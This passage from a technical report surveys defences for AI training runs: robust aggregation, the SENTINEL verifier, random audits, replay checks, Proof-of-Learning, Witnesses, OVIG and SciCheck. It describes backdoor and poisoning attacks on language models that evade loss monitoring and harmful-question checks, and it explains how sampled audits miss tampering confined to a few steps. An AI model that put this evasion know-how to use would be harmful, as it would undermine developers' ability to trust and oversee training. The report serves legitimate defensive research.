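| Fifth participant malicious | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 50 | 10.2 | 0.3 |
| All honest, fifth has unusual data | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 1.0 | 0 |

The fifth participant's malicious update of 50 pulls the average up to 10.2 but leaves the median at 0.3. If that participant sent −50 instead, the median would fall to 0.2. An attacker can therefore still influence the median, but it stays within the range of the honest participants' numbers as long as they are the majority.

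The bottom row shows the disadvantage. Suppose this weight helps the model read Welsh, and only the fifth participant has any Welsh text. Its gradient of 5 is correct and useful, but taking the median discards it. The five numbers alone are not enough to distinguish this gradient from an attack. Varied data also helps attackers, because a harmful number is harder to spot when the honest participants' numbers are widely spread. Gorbunov and colleagues cite a proof that, when participants have different data and some are malicious, no method can guarantee a chosen level of accuracy.

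The median can fail even when all participants use the same data. Gorbunov and colleagues tested it with 16 participants and no attackers, and training did not converge on a good solution. Each participant processed only eight images at a time, so their gradients probably varied widely.

### An early protocol without a trusted server

Gorbunov and colleagues avoid the problem of unequal data by giving every participant the same public dataset. Their protocol needs no trusted server. Each participant combines one portion of the gradient for the whole group, using a rule that limits how much any single contribution can affect the result. If four honest participants send 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and an attacker sends 50, a limit of 0.5 gives a result of 0.375, compared with 0.25 without the attacker. The rule treats the 50 as only 0.5 above the result, which balances the honest numbers' combined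 difference of 0.5 below it.

Even small shifts could add up over thousands of steps, so the protocol also includes random checks. After each step, the participants jointly generate a random number that no one can predict or control, and use it to choose one or more validators. A validator recalculates another participant's gradient instead of computing its own. Everyone has already published a hash of their gradient, so they cannot change it. If the validator reports a mismatch, all the others repeat the calculation and ban the accused or, if the accusation was false, the validator.

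A participant might also refuse to send data, which leaves nothing to recalculate. Any participant can then expel another, but must leave the run too. Honest participants have no reason to do this to one another, so each expulsion removes at least one malicious participant and at most one honest one. If 7 of 16 participants are malicious and one of them expels an honest participant, 6 of the remaining 14 are malicious, a slightly smaller share.

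The researchers tested the protocol on ResNet-18, a small image-recognition model, with 7 of the 16 participants malicious. The group usually banned all seven within 150 steps of the start of an attack. With a strict limit on each contribution, one validator per step was enough against every attack except one, in which the attackers cooperated to keep their numbers within the normal range. Two validators, using an eighth of the group's computing power, were enough against that attack too. Training of ALBERT-large, an early language model, also recovered from the attacks the researchers tried, again with 7 of 16 participants malicious.

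### Monitoring a model split between owners

In Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, each participant computes a gradient for the whole model. Large language models do not fit on a volunteer's GPU, so decentralised projects often use pipeline parallelism, which gives each participant a few layers. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) explain in *Position* why the older defences do not carry over to pipelines. Each stage receives intermediate results only from the stage before it, so there may be nothing to compare them with. Intermediate results also vary more with the text than gradients do, so their average is a poorer guide to what is normal.

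Lu and colleagues showed that one malicious stage could prevent a language model from learning. Their defence has other participants repeat the work, which catches every attack but halves the training speed.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that takes less computation and does not repeat any of the training. Several workers hold copies of each stage and process different text. All traffic between stages passes through trusted machines called verifier nodes. The verifiers keep a moving average of each stage's intermediate results, which at every step consists of nine-tenths of the old average and one-tenth of the new results. They measure how far each worker's results are from the average, using four measures of distance, and check the gradients that travel back between stages in the same way.

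The threshold for an alarm depends on which distances have recently been normal. Suppose the median distance at one stage is 1.2 and the middle half of the distances lie between 1.0 and 1.4, a range of 0.4. A conventional statistical rule multiplies that range by 1.5 to set a margin of 0.6 on either side of the median. The verifier then flags any worker whose distance is 0.6 or less, or 1.8 or more. The software widens or narrows the margin during training to keep the rate of false alarms low, for example below 1 per cent.

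A verifier bans a worker after five violations, or immediately after an extreme one. Each run of 100 clean steps removes one violation from the count. An error in an early stage can make honest workers in later stages look malicious, so the verifiers tell one another which batches are already affected.

Using past steps as a baseline greatly improved the results. When the researchers compared workers only with the current step's average, 77 per cent of those they flagged were honest, and the final loss was 6.25 instead of 3.83.

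Most of the experiments used a model with 600 million weights and 128 workers, at least a quarter of them malicious. In one experiment, the researchers ran SWARM, an existing system for decentralised training, on rented cloud machines. Sabotage disrupted training without verification, but the model continued to learn when SENTINEL protected the run. The largest model had 4 billion weights and used 176 workers. Its final loss was 3.71 with attackers and SENTINEL, compared with 3.67 in a run without attackers.

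### What the detection scores mean

Dolatabadi and colleagues report detection as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged workers that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious workers that were flagged. The score is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 100 per cent means that there were no missed attackers and no false alarms. The table shows three of the results.

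| Model and attack | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights, mixed attacks | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| 4 billion weights, mixed attacks | 94.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% |
| 1.2 billion weights, outdated results sent | 37.5% | 100% | 54.5% |

The paper's conclusion reports F1 scores above 85 per cent, but the score for the 4-billion-weight model was lower. In that case, the verifiers missed nearly a third of the malicious workers.

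The F1 score weighs precision and recall equally, although missed attackers and false alarms have different consequences. A false alarm can remove an honest worker, which wastes a GPU and may cost its owner money. In the test with 1.2 billion weights, five of every eight flagged workers were honest. If this happened often, the run could lose its honest majority.

An undetected attacker can keep sending wrong numbers, but in these tests the attacks that went undetected usually did little damage. On the model with 600 million weights, four kinds of gradient manipulation were never detected, but they raised the final loss only from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99. The verifiers caught every worker that replaced its intermediate results with zeros, an attack that raised the loss to 11.8 in an unprotected run. Missing a weak saboteur is therefore tolerable, but a single undetected participant might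 be enough to insert a backdoor.

SENTINEL also needs most workers at every stage to be honest, because their results determine the baseline. The researchers give a formula for how many malicious workers a run can tolerate if it assigns workers to stages at random:

*b* ≤ *dp*/2 − *p* × √((*d*/2) × ln(*p*/ε))

Here *b* is the number of malicious workers, *p* the number of stages, *d* the number of workers at each stage, and ε the accepted risk that some stage lacks an honest majority. With 16 stages, 100 workers at each and a 1 per cent risk, the run can include up to 492 malicious workers out of 1,600. With only eight workers at each stage, as in the 128-worker runs, the limit is below zero, so the formula provides no guarantee. The formula is conservative, so a small run might still have an honest majority at every stage, but in the experiments the researchers ensured this by fixing the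 number of malicious workers at each stage.

### Backdoors that look like normal training

Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL to stop sabotage, and they treat backdoors as a separate problem. *FedDetox* (2026), a paper on federated learning, explains why defences against sabotage struggle with backdoors. These defences look for updates that differ statistically from the rest, but an update that adds a backdoor can resemble one from an honest participant and leave the model's general performance unchanged.

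Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised training, tested an attack by a participant who controlled one stage of a pipeline. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights into four stages and gave the attacker the second. The attacker could not see the users' text or the model's answers. The other participants fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance, while the attacker tried to make it answer harmful requests whenever a trigger word was present.

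With the trigger, the backdoored model gave unsafe answers to 94 per cent of harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the model's safeguards, but led to unsafe answers to only about 20 per cent. Without the trigger, the backdoored model behaved much like the normally trained one. Its loss on the finance data barely changed, so someone watching the training would have seen nothing wrong.

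Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model more safety training, and the attack still worked on about 60 per cent of harmful requests. A cruder version of the attack caused a visible jump in the loss, and the same safety training removed its backdoor. Developers can therefore catch or repair some attacks with ordinary methods, but a normal-looking loss curve does not rule out a backdoor.

The attacker knew which published model the group was starting from and which layers it would receive. An attacker could realistically know both in an open project. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary of the study, warns that verification systems that learn what normal training looks like may offer no security against such an attack. The warning is plausible, but the researchers did not test SENTINEL or any other verification system.

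In *Ghost in the Cloud*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied training in which participants send updates to a central server. They tested three language models, which came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families according to an online summary. A single malicious participant added a trigger that made the shared model give harmful answers, and the attack succeeded 80 per cent of the time.

The server had two defences. One rejected updates that made the model worse at its normal tasks, and the other checked whether each updated model would answer harmful questions. Both worked against simple attacks, but they detected the disguised attack only 7 per cent of the time. Harmful questions that lack the trigger do not reveal a backdoor, and the people running the server do not know the trigger. Tang and colleagues reported similar results in an earlier version of the study, presented at a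 2025 workshop, with more than 70 per cent success and less than 5 per cent detection.

Defences have worked better in decentralised reinforcement learning, where participants use the model to answer prompts and share the answers as text. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen describe attacks that succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time, but two defences stopped all but one type of attack. Text may be easier to check than a gradient, because another participant can read it or test how likely the model was to write it.

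### Random audits

Training on honest data tends to erase a backdoor gradually, because nothing in that data reinforces it. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this effect would protect a model whose owner also audited a few training steps. They simulated 100 trainers, half of them malicious. At each step, the owner chose one trainer to update a ResNet-18 model.

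With honest updates alone, the backdoor still worked 99.5 per cent of the time. When the owner also audited a tenth of the steps, the backdoor's success rate fell to 7.2 per cent. The model's accuracy on normal images stayed at about 80 per cent, and the audits added 2.8 per cent to the running time.

The audits achieved this mainly by penalising trainers caught sending malicious updates. Each trainer had a weight that determined how likely the owner was to choose it, and the owner cut that weight by a fifth after each offence, so ten offences would reduce it to about 11 per cent of its original value. Malicious trainers therefore took part less and less, which gave honest updates time to erase the backdoor. Blocking malicious updates mattered less. The researchers assumed that an audit would recognise 90 per cent of them, so auditing a tenth of the steps would block only 9 per cent.

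The owner also has to keep the planned length of the run secret, because honest updates need time to erase a backdoor. A backdoor in a small image model may be easier to erase than one in a language model, where the trigger might rarely appear in honest data.

Dolatabadi and colleagues rejected random audits as a defence against sabotage because some attacks ruin training within a few steps, before an audit is likely to catch them. Seddik and colleagues' result is compatible with this because it concerned a backdoor that attackers had to keep renewing. A project could use continuous monitoring to catch sudden damage and audits to catch slow changes that look normal, although no one appears to have tested the combination on a large language model.

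### Using these defences in a cluster with one owner

A compromised server in a company's cluster is much like a Byzantine participant. It has valid keys, the other machines are set up to receive its gradients, and it can send them any numbers. A faulty chip that keeps producing large errors creates a similar problem, so a company could justify some of these defences on reliability grounds alone.

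A single owner also avoids several difficulties of open projects. It decides which data each machine receives, so it can spread unusual text evenly. It knows every machine in the cluster, so an attacker cannot join many times under false names. It can also provide the trusted verifiers that SENTINEL requires. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a verifier costs about 15 cents an hour on Amazon's cloud, compared with $1.21 for a worker with a GPU. But a company's cluster moves data much faster than an internet project's, so its verifiers would need far more capacity.

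Robust aggregation would require changes to all-reduce. In a ring, the chips pass along a running total, but taking a median or limiting each contribution requires the separate numbers. In Gorbunov and colleagues' method, each participant instead collects one portion of the gradient from everyone else. This requires about as much communication as ordinary all-reduce, but combining the numbers takes more computation. In a large cluster, thousands of chips might have to wait for this extra computation at every step.

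The assumption of an honest majority is harder to satisfy in a company's cluster than in an open project. Participants in an open project usually manage their own machines and passwords, so someone who breaks into one machine does not automatically gain access to the others. Machines in a company's cluster often run the same software, receive jobs from the same scheduler and give access to the same administrators. In the second campaign against Ray, attackers used the scheduler to run their program on every machine in a cluster.

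If someone alters the training software on every machine, comparing the machines' results may not reveal it. Suppose the altered software adds 0.2 to each of the honest numbers 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The average and the median both rise from 0.3 to 0.5, and no number stands out. SENTINEL's moving average might reveal a sudden change across the whole cluster, because it compares new results with earlier ones. But SENTINEL sets its baseline during a warm-up of about 1,000 steps, so the owner would have to verify the software before training starts.

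Comparing the numbers that workers send is more useful when only some machines are affected. Tian's former colleagues say that only a few of the machines in ByteDance's Goku project showed faults at any one time. Such a comparison might have led the engineers to those machines sooner, provided the faults changed those numbers.

A company can make its cluster more like a group of independent participants by managing the verifiers separately from the workers. The two groups would run different software and have different administrators, so that one stolen password or altered program could not compromise both. The same separation would protect audits, because an auditing machine that ran the same altered software as the workers would repeat the error it is supposed to find.

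## Checking a run by repeating parts of it

A developer that doubts a training step can run it again and compare the new result with the recorded one. An outside auditor can do the same if the developer hands over its records. Researchers call this replay, and it needs only one machine that the auditor trusts, rather than an honest majority of machines. Repeating a whole frontier run would cost as much as the original, so most proposals repeat a small sample of steps. A sample will probably reveal tampering that affects hundreds of steps but miss tampering that affects only one. Replay also fails to expose some problems, such as poisoned training data, because it reproduces them.

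### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) set out an early method of this kind in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted it to let the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it, and to let projects that rely on untrusted workers check the workers' results.

The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals. It also records the settings, the training examples used at each step and a hash of those examples, and then signs the record. A verifier loads one saved copy of the weights, trains it on the recorded examples in the recorded order, and compares the result with the next saved copy. The verifier accepts small differences, because repeating the same training rarely produces exactly the same weights.

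To save work, the verifier replays only a few stretches from each pass through the data, choosing those in which the weights changed most. This helps catch a forger who invents checkpoints instead of training, because the invented checkpoints are likely to include a large change in the weights somewhere. The rule is less useful against tampering, because someone who altered the weights slightly would leave no such change.

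The repeated stretches have to be short because differences from the original run build up. Jia and colleagues measured this on ResNet-20, a small image-recognition model, by comparing the differences with the distance between two separately trained models. After one repeated step, the weights were off by about 0.1 per cent of that distance. After all 78,000 steps, they were off by 95.5 per cent, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original as a separately trained one. Making the software use repeatable arithmetic reduced the figure to about 57 per cent, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

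The record also has to show where the starting weights came from, because a backdoor in them could survive a faultless run. If the trainer says the weights were random, the verifier can run a statistical test. For ResNet-20, the test could tell trained weights from random ones after about seven training steps. If the weights came from an earlier model, that model needs its own record, and so on back to a random start.

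Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computing as honest training. Later researchers used less computing to produce false records that passed the check, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a version of the check that resists such forgery as a task for future research. Even a perfect version would mainly target cheats who want to save computing power. An attacker who wants to subvert a model may be willing to use more than an honest trainer would.

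### Testing what a model has just read

A trainer may want to hide some of the data it used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a low-compute way to test whether a model had learned from the data its developer declared. They relied on the fact that, for a while after training on a passage, a language model predicts it slightly better than similar text it has never seen.

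The verifier scores a passage by taking the average loss on text kept out of training and subtracting the loss on the passage. Suppose a checkpoint has a loss of 3.40 on the text kept out of training and 3.35 on a passage that, according to the record, it has just trained on. The passage's score is 0.05. A passage that the record places later in the run should score about zero. If the supposedly recent passage also scores about zero, the model probably did not train on it at that point.

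Choi and colleagues found the pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and in three models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1 billion weights. It was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when updates are smaller. Testing 1 per cent of the data took 1.3 per cent of the original run's computing. Replaying suspicious stretches would take additional computing.

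A dishonest trainer might also search for a harmless dataset that appears to lead to the same weights. To prevent this, the software derives the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character of the dataset would produce a completely different order, which would not fit the pattern in the checkpoints. This defence doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the data does not exist before the run begins.

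The test is better at finding missing data than extra data. In one experiment, the researchers secretly added computer code equal to 5 per cent of the data in one stretch. The test missed it because the verifier did not have the added code and so could not measure the model's loss on it. But the weights changed more than usual in that stretch, and replaying it confirmed the discrepancy. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition confined to a few stretches would escape their tests. They also say the method cannot yet detect an inserted backdoor, or small changes to the weights that might create one.

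### Why two honest chips disagree

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each calculation, so the order of additions can affect the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4.

| Order | First addition | Second addition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 + 0.4, then + 0.4 | 100.4, rounded to 100 | 100.4, rounded to 100 |
| 0.4 + 0.4, then + 100 | 0.8 | 100.8, rounded to 101 |

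Different types of GPU can get different totals for the same sum without any tampering. A GPU splits a large sum among many small processors that work at the same time, and different types split it differently. The totals first differ in their last digits, but the differences grow because each training step builds on the one before.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software version and random seed and turning on the settings for repeatable arithmetic. An image-recognition model still reached 89.9 per cent accuracy on one type and 90.7 per cent on another. Results are easier to reproduce on identical servers. In their study of faulty chips, Ma and colleagues fixed the order of every calculation, and healthy servers then produced identical results,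 down to the last bit.

Calculating with extra digits and then rounding them away removes most of the differences between GPU types. This fails when a result lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. If one GPU computes 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. Srivastava and colleagues therefore have the trainer record which way it rounded in such close cases. The auditor then rounds the same way, so both get the same number.

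With this method, repeated runs matched exactly across the three types of GPU, for an image model with 23 million weights and a GPT-2 model with 117 million. Because the matches are exact, an auditor can compare hashes without deciding how large a difference to tolerate. If the final hashes differ, the two sides can find the first disagreement by repeatedly halving the run, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints. They can then ask a judge to repeat only the disputed part.

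The auditor, however, has to train the whole model again. Srivastava and colleagues had in mind a small company that pays a service to train a model and later becomes suspicious. A second run of that size is affordable, but few outsiders could repeat a run that used thousands of GPUs for months.

### The odds of catching a bad step

Replaying a random sample costs far less. Call a step bad if its recorded result differs from what the declared procedure would have produced. Suppose an auditor has a 1 per cent chance of replaying each step, independently of the others, and recognises every bad step that they replay. The chance of missing one bad step is 0.99, and the chance of missing all of *k* bad steps is 0.99 multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

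1 − 0.99ᵏ

| Bad steps in the run | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 459 | 99% |

The formula does not include the length of the run. In a run of a million steps, 459 bad ones make up less than 0.05 per cent, yet the auditor would almost certainly catch at least one. A 1 per cent sample would include only four or five of the 459, so catching one would not identify the rest, but it would give the team a reason to replay more steps.

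If the comparison is unreliable and the auditor recognises only half of the bad steps they replay, the chance of catching at least one of 100 bad steps falls from 63 to 39 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the trainer cannot predict which steps the auditor will choose and cannot change the record afterwards.

If only one step is bad, the auditor's chance of catching it equals the share of the run that is replayed, so a 99 per cent chance requires replaying 99 per cent of the run. When few steps are bad, auditors therefore have to rely mainly on checks that need little enough computation to be applied throughout the run.

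| Change | Check that does not depend on sampling |
|---|---|
| Someone replaces the weights between two steps | Compare the weights at the end of each step with those at the start of the next |
| Someone adds or alters training text | Compare the hash of each batch with a list for the approved data |
| Someone changes the training program | Compare the program's hash with that of the approved version |
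| A chip or a network message introduces a very large error | Record the gradient norm and replay every unusual step |

A small wrong number within one step would pass all four checks. Authenticating network messages, as sRDMA does, would stop forged messages between machines, and the checksums in ByteDance's AEGIS system would catch some errors within a chip. If those measures also fail, the only remaining check is random replay, which has a 1 per cent chance of catching the wrong number.

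### A signed record of every training step

In *Training Witnesses* (September 2026), Liu and Sharma describe a system called Witnesses that combines random replay with several checks that cover every step. They designed it mainly to help researchers trust one another's results, and they run a public leaderboard of certified training runs.

A checking program runs alongside the training job and builds a chain of signed records. The first records identify the starting weights, the training procedure and the checking program itself. Each training step then adds a record in this order:

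1. The program records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser state and the batch of text before the update.
2. The trainer performs the update, and the program records fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
3. The program computes a random-looking number from the records so far. In about 1 per cent of steps, this number calls for a replay.
4. If so, the program repeats the update from the saved starting state and compares the results.
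5. The program signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one, and replaces its signing key.

The trainer has to commit to the result of each step before anyone knows whether the program will replay it, so the trainer cannot cheat only on steps that won't be checked. The hashes link the records into a tamper-evident log.

A verifier can later examine the chain without repeating any training. They check that the fingerprints at the end of each step match those at the start of the next, which would reveal most attempts to swap the weights between steps. They also check that the published model belongs to the chain. The chain provides some evidence of how the training software arrived at the model's weights, which a signature on a checkpoint cannot provide.

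The record also lets a verifier ask whether a particular passage was in the training data. The program limits the size of the training procedure because a dishonest trainer could otherwise hide a dataset inside the procedure and train the model on undeclared data.

### The parameter sketch

The fingerprint of the weights has to be quick to compute, because the program needs a new one at every step. It also has to tolerate tiny rounding differences, because a verifier may recompute it on different hardware. Those differences would completely change an ordinary hash. Liu and Sharma use a sketch, which is a small number of weighted sums of the model's weights.

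A simplified example has three weights and two sums. The first sum adds the weights. The second sum adds the first weight, twice the second weight and three times the third.

| Weights | First sum | Second sum | Does the sketch change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | Original |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | No |

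Changing one or two weights always alters at least one of the sums. To leave both sums the same, an attacker has to change all three weights in the right proportions. The real system uses randomly chosen sums, and the same rule applies to each row of a weight matrix. If the sketch has 50 sums for a row, an attacker has to change at least 51 weights in that row to avoid detection.

When the system replays a step, it also compares one randomly chosen weight with the recorded value to check for such hidden changes. The more weights an attacker has altered, the more likely this comparison is to find one.

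The mathematical guarantee of detecting hidden changes is weak, however. For each altered step, the guaranteed chance of detection is roughly the chance of a replay multiplied by the share of weights altered. If the chance of a replay is 1% and a hidden change affects 1,000 of a model's 2 billion weights, the guaranteed chance is 0.01 × 1,000 ÷ 2,000,000,000, or one in 200 million. The case for the sketch therefore rests mostly on how hard it is to find a hidden change that would be useful to an attacker.

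Liu and Sharma tested this on a model with 100 million weights. They trained it honestly, then tried to change its answers to chosen inputs while leaving the sketch and the model's ordinary behaviour the same. The sketch still differed measurably for every altered model they report. Reducing the difference made it harder to change the chosen answers without damaging the model's ordinary predictions. This is encouraging, but they tested only one kind of attack on one small model, and they designed both the attack and the defence.

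### Tests, overheads and the program that signs

The main experiments used language models with 100 million to about 2 billion weights. In one set, the researchers secretly replaced, added or removed passages of training text. By replaying 1 per cent of steps, the system caught nearly every attack that used at least as much text as earlier research suggests is needed to poison a model effectively. In the same comparison, Choi and colleagues' memory test did not reliably detect added text.

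The altered passages were spread evenly through the run, so there were many bad steps for random replay to catch. An attacker who concentrated the same text in a handful of steps would be much more likely to escape the sample.

The paper also seems too optimistic about repeated attempts. An abandoned run counts as a failure, so a cheat cannot keep restarting unnoticed until the checks miss the bad steps. Liu and Sharma say that, with 1 per cent of steps checked, a cheat would need about 100 full training runs on average to get one through. By the sampling formula, that figure assumes about 459 bad steps in each run. A run with a single bad step would get through 99 per cent of the time, unless one of the other checks caught it.

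For a model with 2.02 billion weights split between two GPUs, the Witnesses system increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. At that rate, a run planned for 100 days could take 119. ByteDance's AEGIS, which looks for faulty chips, slowed training by less than 1 per cent. Witnesses covers far more than AEGIS, but a frontier developer would need a strong reason to accept a delay of that size. The overhead on thousands of GPUs could also be quite different, because Witnesses saves time by copying data while the chips wait for one another.

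The whole record depends on the checking program, which runs on the trainer's own machine, where the trainer may control the training code, memory and storage. In their proof, Liu and Sharma assume that a cryptographic method, such as a zero-knowledge proof, verifies the program. That would be slow, so the working version instead hides its secret keys in deliberately obscure code. The researchers assume that a trainer cannot imitate the program, copy its code or modify it without breaking the record. They call this an engineering assumption and describe their protection of the surrounding Python software as "best-effort".

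Anyone who extracted the keys could sign a false history with valid fingerprints at every step. A state would have the skill and motive to try. An intruder who has taken over a company's training servers could also try this, although an honest company could make it harder by keeping the signing keys on separate machines.

Liu and Sharma also make no claims about the starting weights, so that their system can certify the further training of existing models. The record identifies these weights, and the verifier has access to them, but a backdoor already in them would remain even if the whole run were certified. Proof-of-Learning's requirement that every earlier model have its own record would be a good addition to their system.

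### Comparing gradients on different hardware

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model, and auditors who want to check the work on other types of GPU. Exact matches are unrealistic, so the auditors need to know how much difference is normal.

The researchers first run honest training on a range of GPUs and record how much the gradients differ. They then triple those differences to set limits with some margin. If half of the gradient's numbers normally differ by no more than 0.001, and nine-tenths by no more than 0.004, the limits become 0.003 and 0.012. A stretch of training fails if its differences exceed either limit. Using several limits prevents a large change in a few numbers from being hidden by an average.

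After training, the provider publishes a hash that commits it to its saved weights. The system chooses which stretches to audit only after this commitment. Five committee members replay each stretch and compute two gradients on the same batch, one with their own final weights and one with the provider's. The stretch passes if a majority finds the difference within the limits.

In tests on language and image models, the limits exposed every shortcut the researchers tried, including skipping a tenth of a batch and reusing an old gradient. They also tested a provider who tried to change selected answers while staying within the limits. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, this manipulation succeeded 86 per cent of the time without any check and never under OVIG. When auditors instead compared weights in the style of Proof-of-Learning, it failed if they checked individual steps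 but always succeeded if they checked stretches of 2,000 steps.

Ordinary tests of the finished model would not have been enough to detect the tampering. In a separate experiment on an image model, all ten attempts to change a chosen answer succeeded, while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent.

OVIG's success rates apply only to stretches that the committee replays. The recommended arrangement divides a run of a million steps into 500 stretches of 2,000 steps, and the committee replays 25 of them. Someone who tampered with only one stretch would have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding the audit. The arrangement increases the computing required by 14.3 per cent and needs 1,996 times less storage than keeping the evidence for every step.

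To discourage cheating, the design requires a provider to pay a deposit, about $493 in the researchers' example, which the provider loses if it fails an audit. This makes sense for a business that might skip work to save on computing costs, but it would not deter an intelligence service that wanted to plant a backdoor.

Su and colleagues also assume that most committee members are honest. They exclude attacks on the optimiser's saved state, and they warn that limits set for one arrangement may not suit a very different one. Their cost estimate is for fine-tuning only 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights, so it gives little indication of the cost of checking a full training run.

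### Fabricated runs

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well statistics alone can distinguish honest training from fabrication. The verifier trains a similar model and records measurements of the gradient at each step. Software then checks whether the measurements from a submitted run look normal. As a separate check, the verifier replays ten stretches of 50 steps.

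The statistical checks detected crude tampering. One measures how far the numbers in a gradient point in the same direction. Randomly reversing the signs of 30 per cent of them should reduce this measure to 16 per cent of its normal value, a drop that is easy to detect. Reversing 10 per cent leaves it at 64 per cent, and the check missed every such run on two of the three models.

In the fabricated runs, a simulated cheat stopped training early and filled in the rest of the record with slightly altered copies of genuine measurements. None of the statistical detectors did much better than chance at telling these runs from honest ones. A cluster's own monitoring can be fooled in the same way. If an intruder controls the software that reports the loss and the gradient norm, normal readings are not evidence that training is normal.

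Replay caught fabrication at about the rate the sampling formula predicts. If a tenth of a run is false and the verifier replays ten stretches, the formula gives a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, chance of catching it. The researchers measured between 51 and 69 per cent. Replaying 29 stretches would raise the chance to 95 per cent. But someone who tampered with a single stretch, for example to plant a backdoor, would have only a 1.5 to 12 per cent chance of being caught.

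In the replay experiments, rounding differences on one model forced the verifier to accept such large discrepancies that a stretch passed even though the cheat had stopped training 35 steps into it. The researchers also warn that if the verifier announces its choice of stretches gradually, the trainer can fabricate the rest of the run without risk once the verifier has used up all ten.

SciCheck's models had at most 500,000 weights, and verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the model. The verifier's own reference run used most of this computing, while the replays took less than two seconds. The total computing required would rule the method out for a large model.

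| Work | Who replays, and how much | What they compare | Largest language or other model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | An auditor, the whole run | Hashes of the weights | 117 million weights | At least one more full run |
| Liu and Sharma | A program on the trainer's machine, 1% of steps | Sketches and optimiser state | 2.02 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
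| Su and colleagues | A committee of five, 5% of stretches | Gradients | 4 billion weights, most of them fixed | 14.3% more computing |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A verifier, ten stretches | Weights and gradient statistics | 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining |

The largest of these models to be trained in full is about 200 times smaller than Llama 3 405B, and it was trained on two GPUs instead of 16,000. At frontier scale, even a single training step is hard for an outside auditor to repeat, because it requires enough memory for several terabytes of weights and optimiser state, and enough GPUs to process millions of tokens.

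### Faults that replay exposes and faults that it repeats

Replaying a step reveals a problem only if the problem affects the original and the repeat differently. The table assumes that the auditor has chosen an affected step.

| Problem in the original run | Replay on the same machine with the same software | Replay on a separate machine with trusted software |
|---|---|---|
| Forged gradient on the network | Exposes it, unless the attacker interferes again | Exposes it |
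| Chip that fails occasionally | Usually exposes it | Exposes it |
| Chip that fails the same way every time | Repeats it | Exposes it |
| Mathematics library altered in one server's memory | Repeats it | Exposes it |
| Training software altered on every machine | Repeats it | Exposes it |
| Poisoned training data | Repeats it | Repeats it |
| Backdoor in the starting weights | Repeats it | Repeats it |

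The Witnesses system replays steps on the trainer's own hardware, so a chip with a consistent defect could produce the same wrong answer twice. OVIG's committee uses other machines and would be more likely to notice the error. Separate hardware is not enough if the auditor installs the same altered software on it, so the auditor also needs a copy of the software that was built from reviewed code and kept where the cluster's administrators cannot change it.

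If an auditor starts from a checkpoint that was altered in storage, every later step will replay correctly, because the run also continued from that file. The auditor can detect the alteration only by comparing the file with the weights that the previous step produced. This is another reason to link the record of each step to the next, which SciCheck does not yet do.

Replaying steps with trusted software might have shortened the search at ByteDance, where the faults did not reliably reappear when engineers reran the jobs. With a record of the weights and data at each step, they could have repeated a bad step on a separate machine with a clean copy of PyTorch and compared the result with the recorded one, without waiting for the fault to return.

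Poisoned data is a harder problem, and Banerjee and Aarne consider it the main route for both sabotage and subversion. SciCheck's verifier rejected every run with corrupted labels, but only because it used the correct labels in the replay. If the poison is already in the approved dataset, the auditor trains on the same text and gets the same weights. If investigators later identify a poisoned passage, they can still search the hashes in a Witnesses record to find out whether a model trained on it, provided the run used the same wording.

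## Cryptographic proofs, attested hardware and what outsiders can check

An auditor who replays part of a training run needs the developer's data and weights, which the developer may refuse to hand over. Two technologies could give outsiders evidence without that access. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. Attestation lets a chip sign a statement about the firmware and software it is running. Researchers have proved individual training steps, mostly for small models, and cloud companies offer GPUs that support attestation. Neither technology can yet show an outsider that a frontier model was trained the way the developer claims.

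### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

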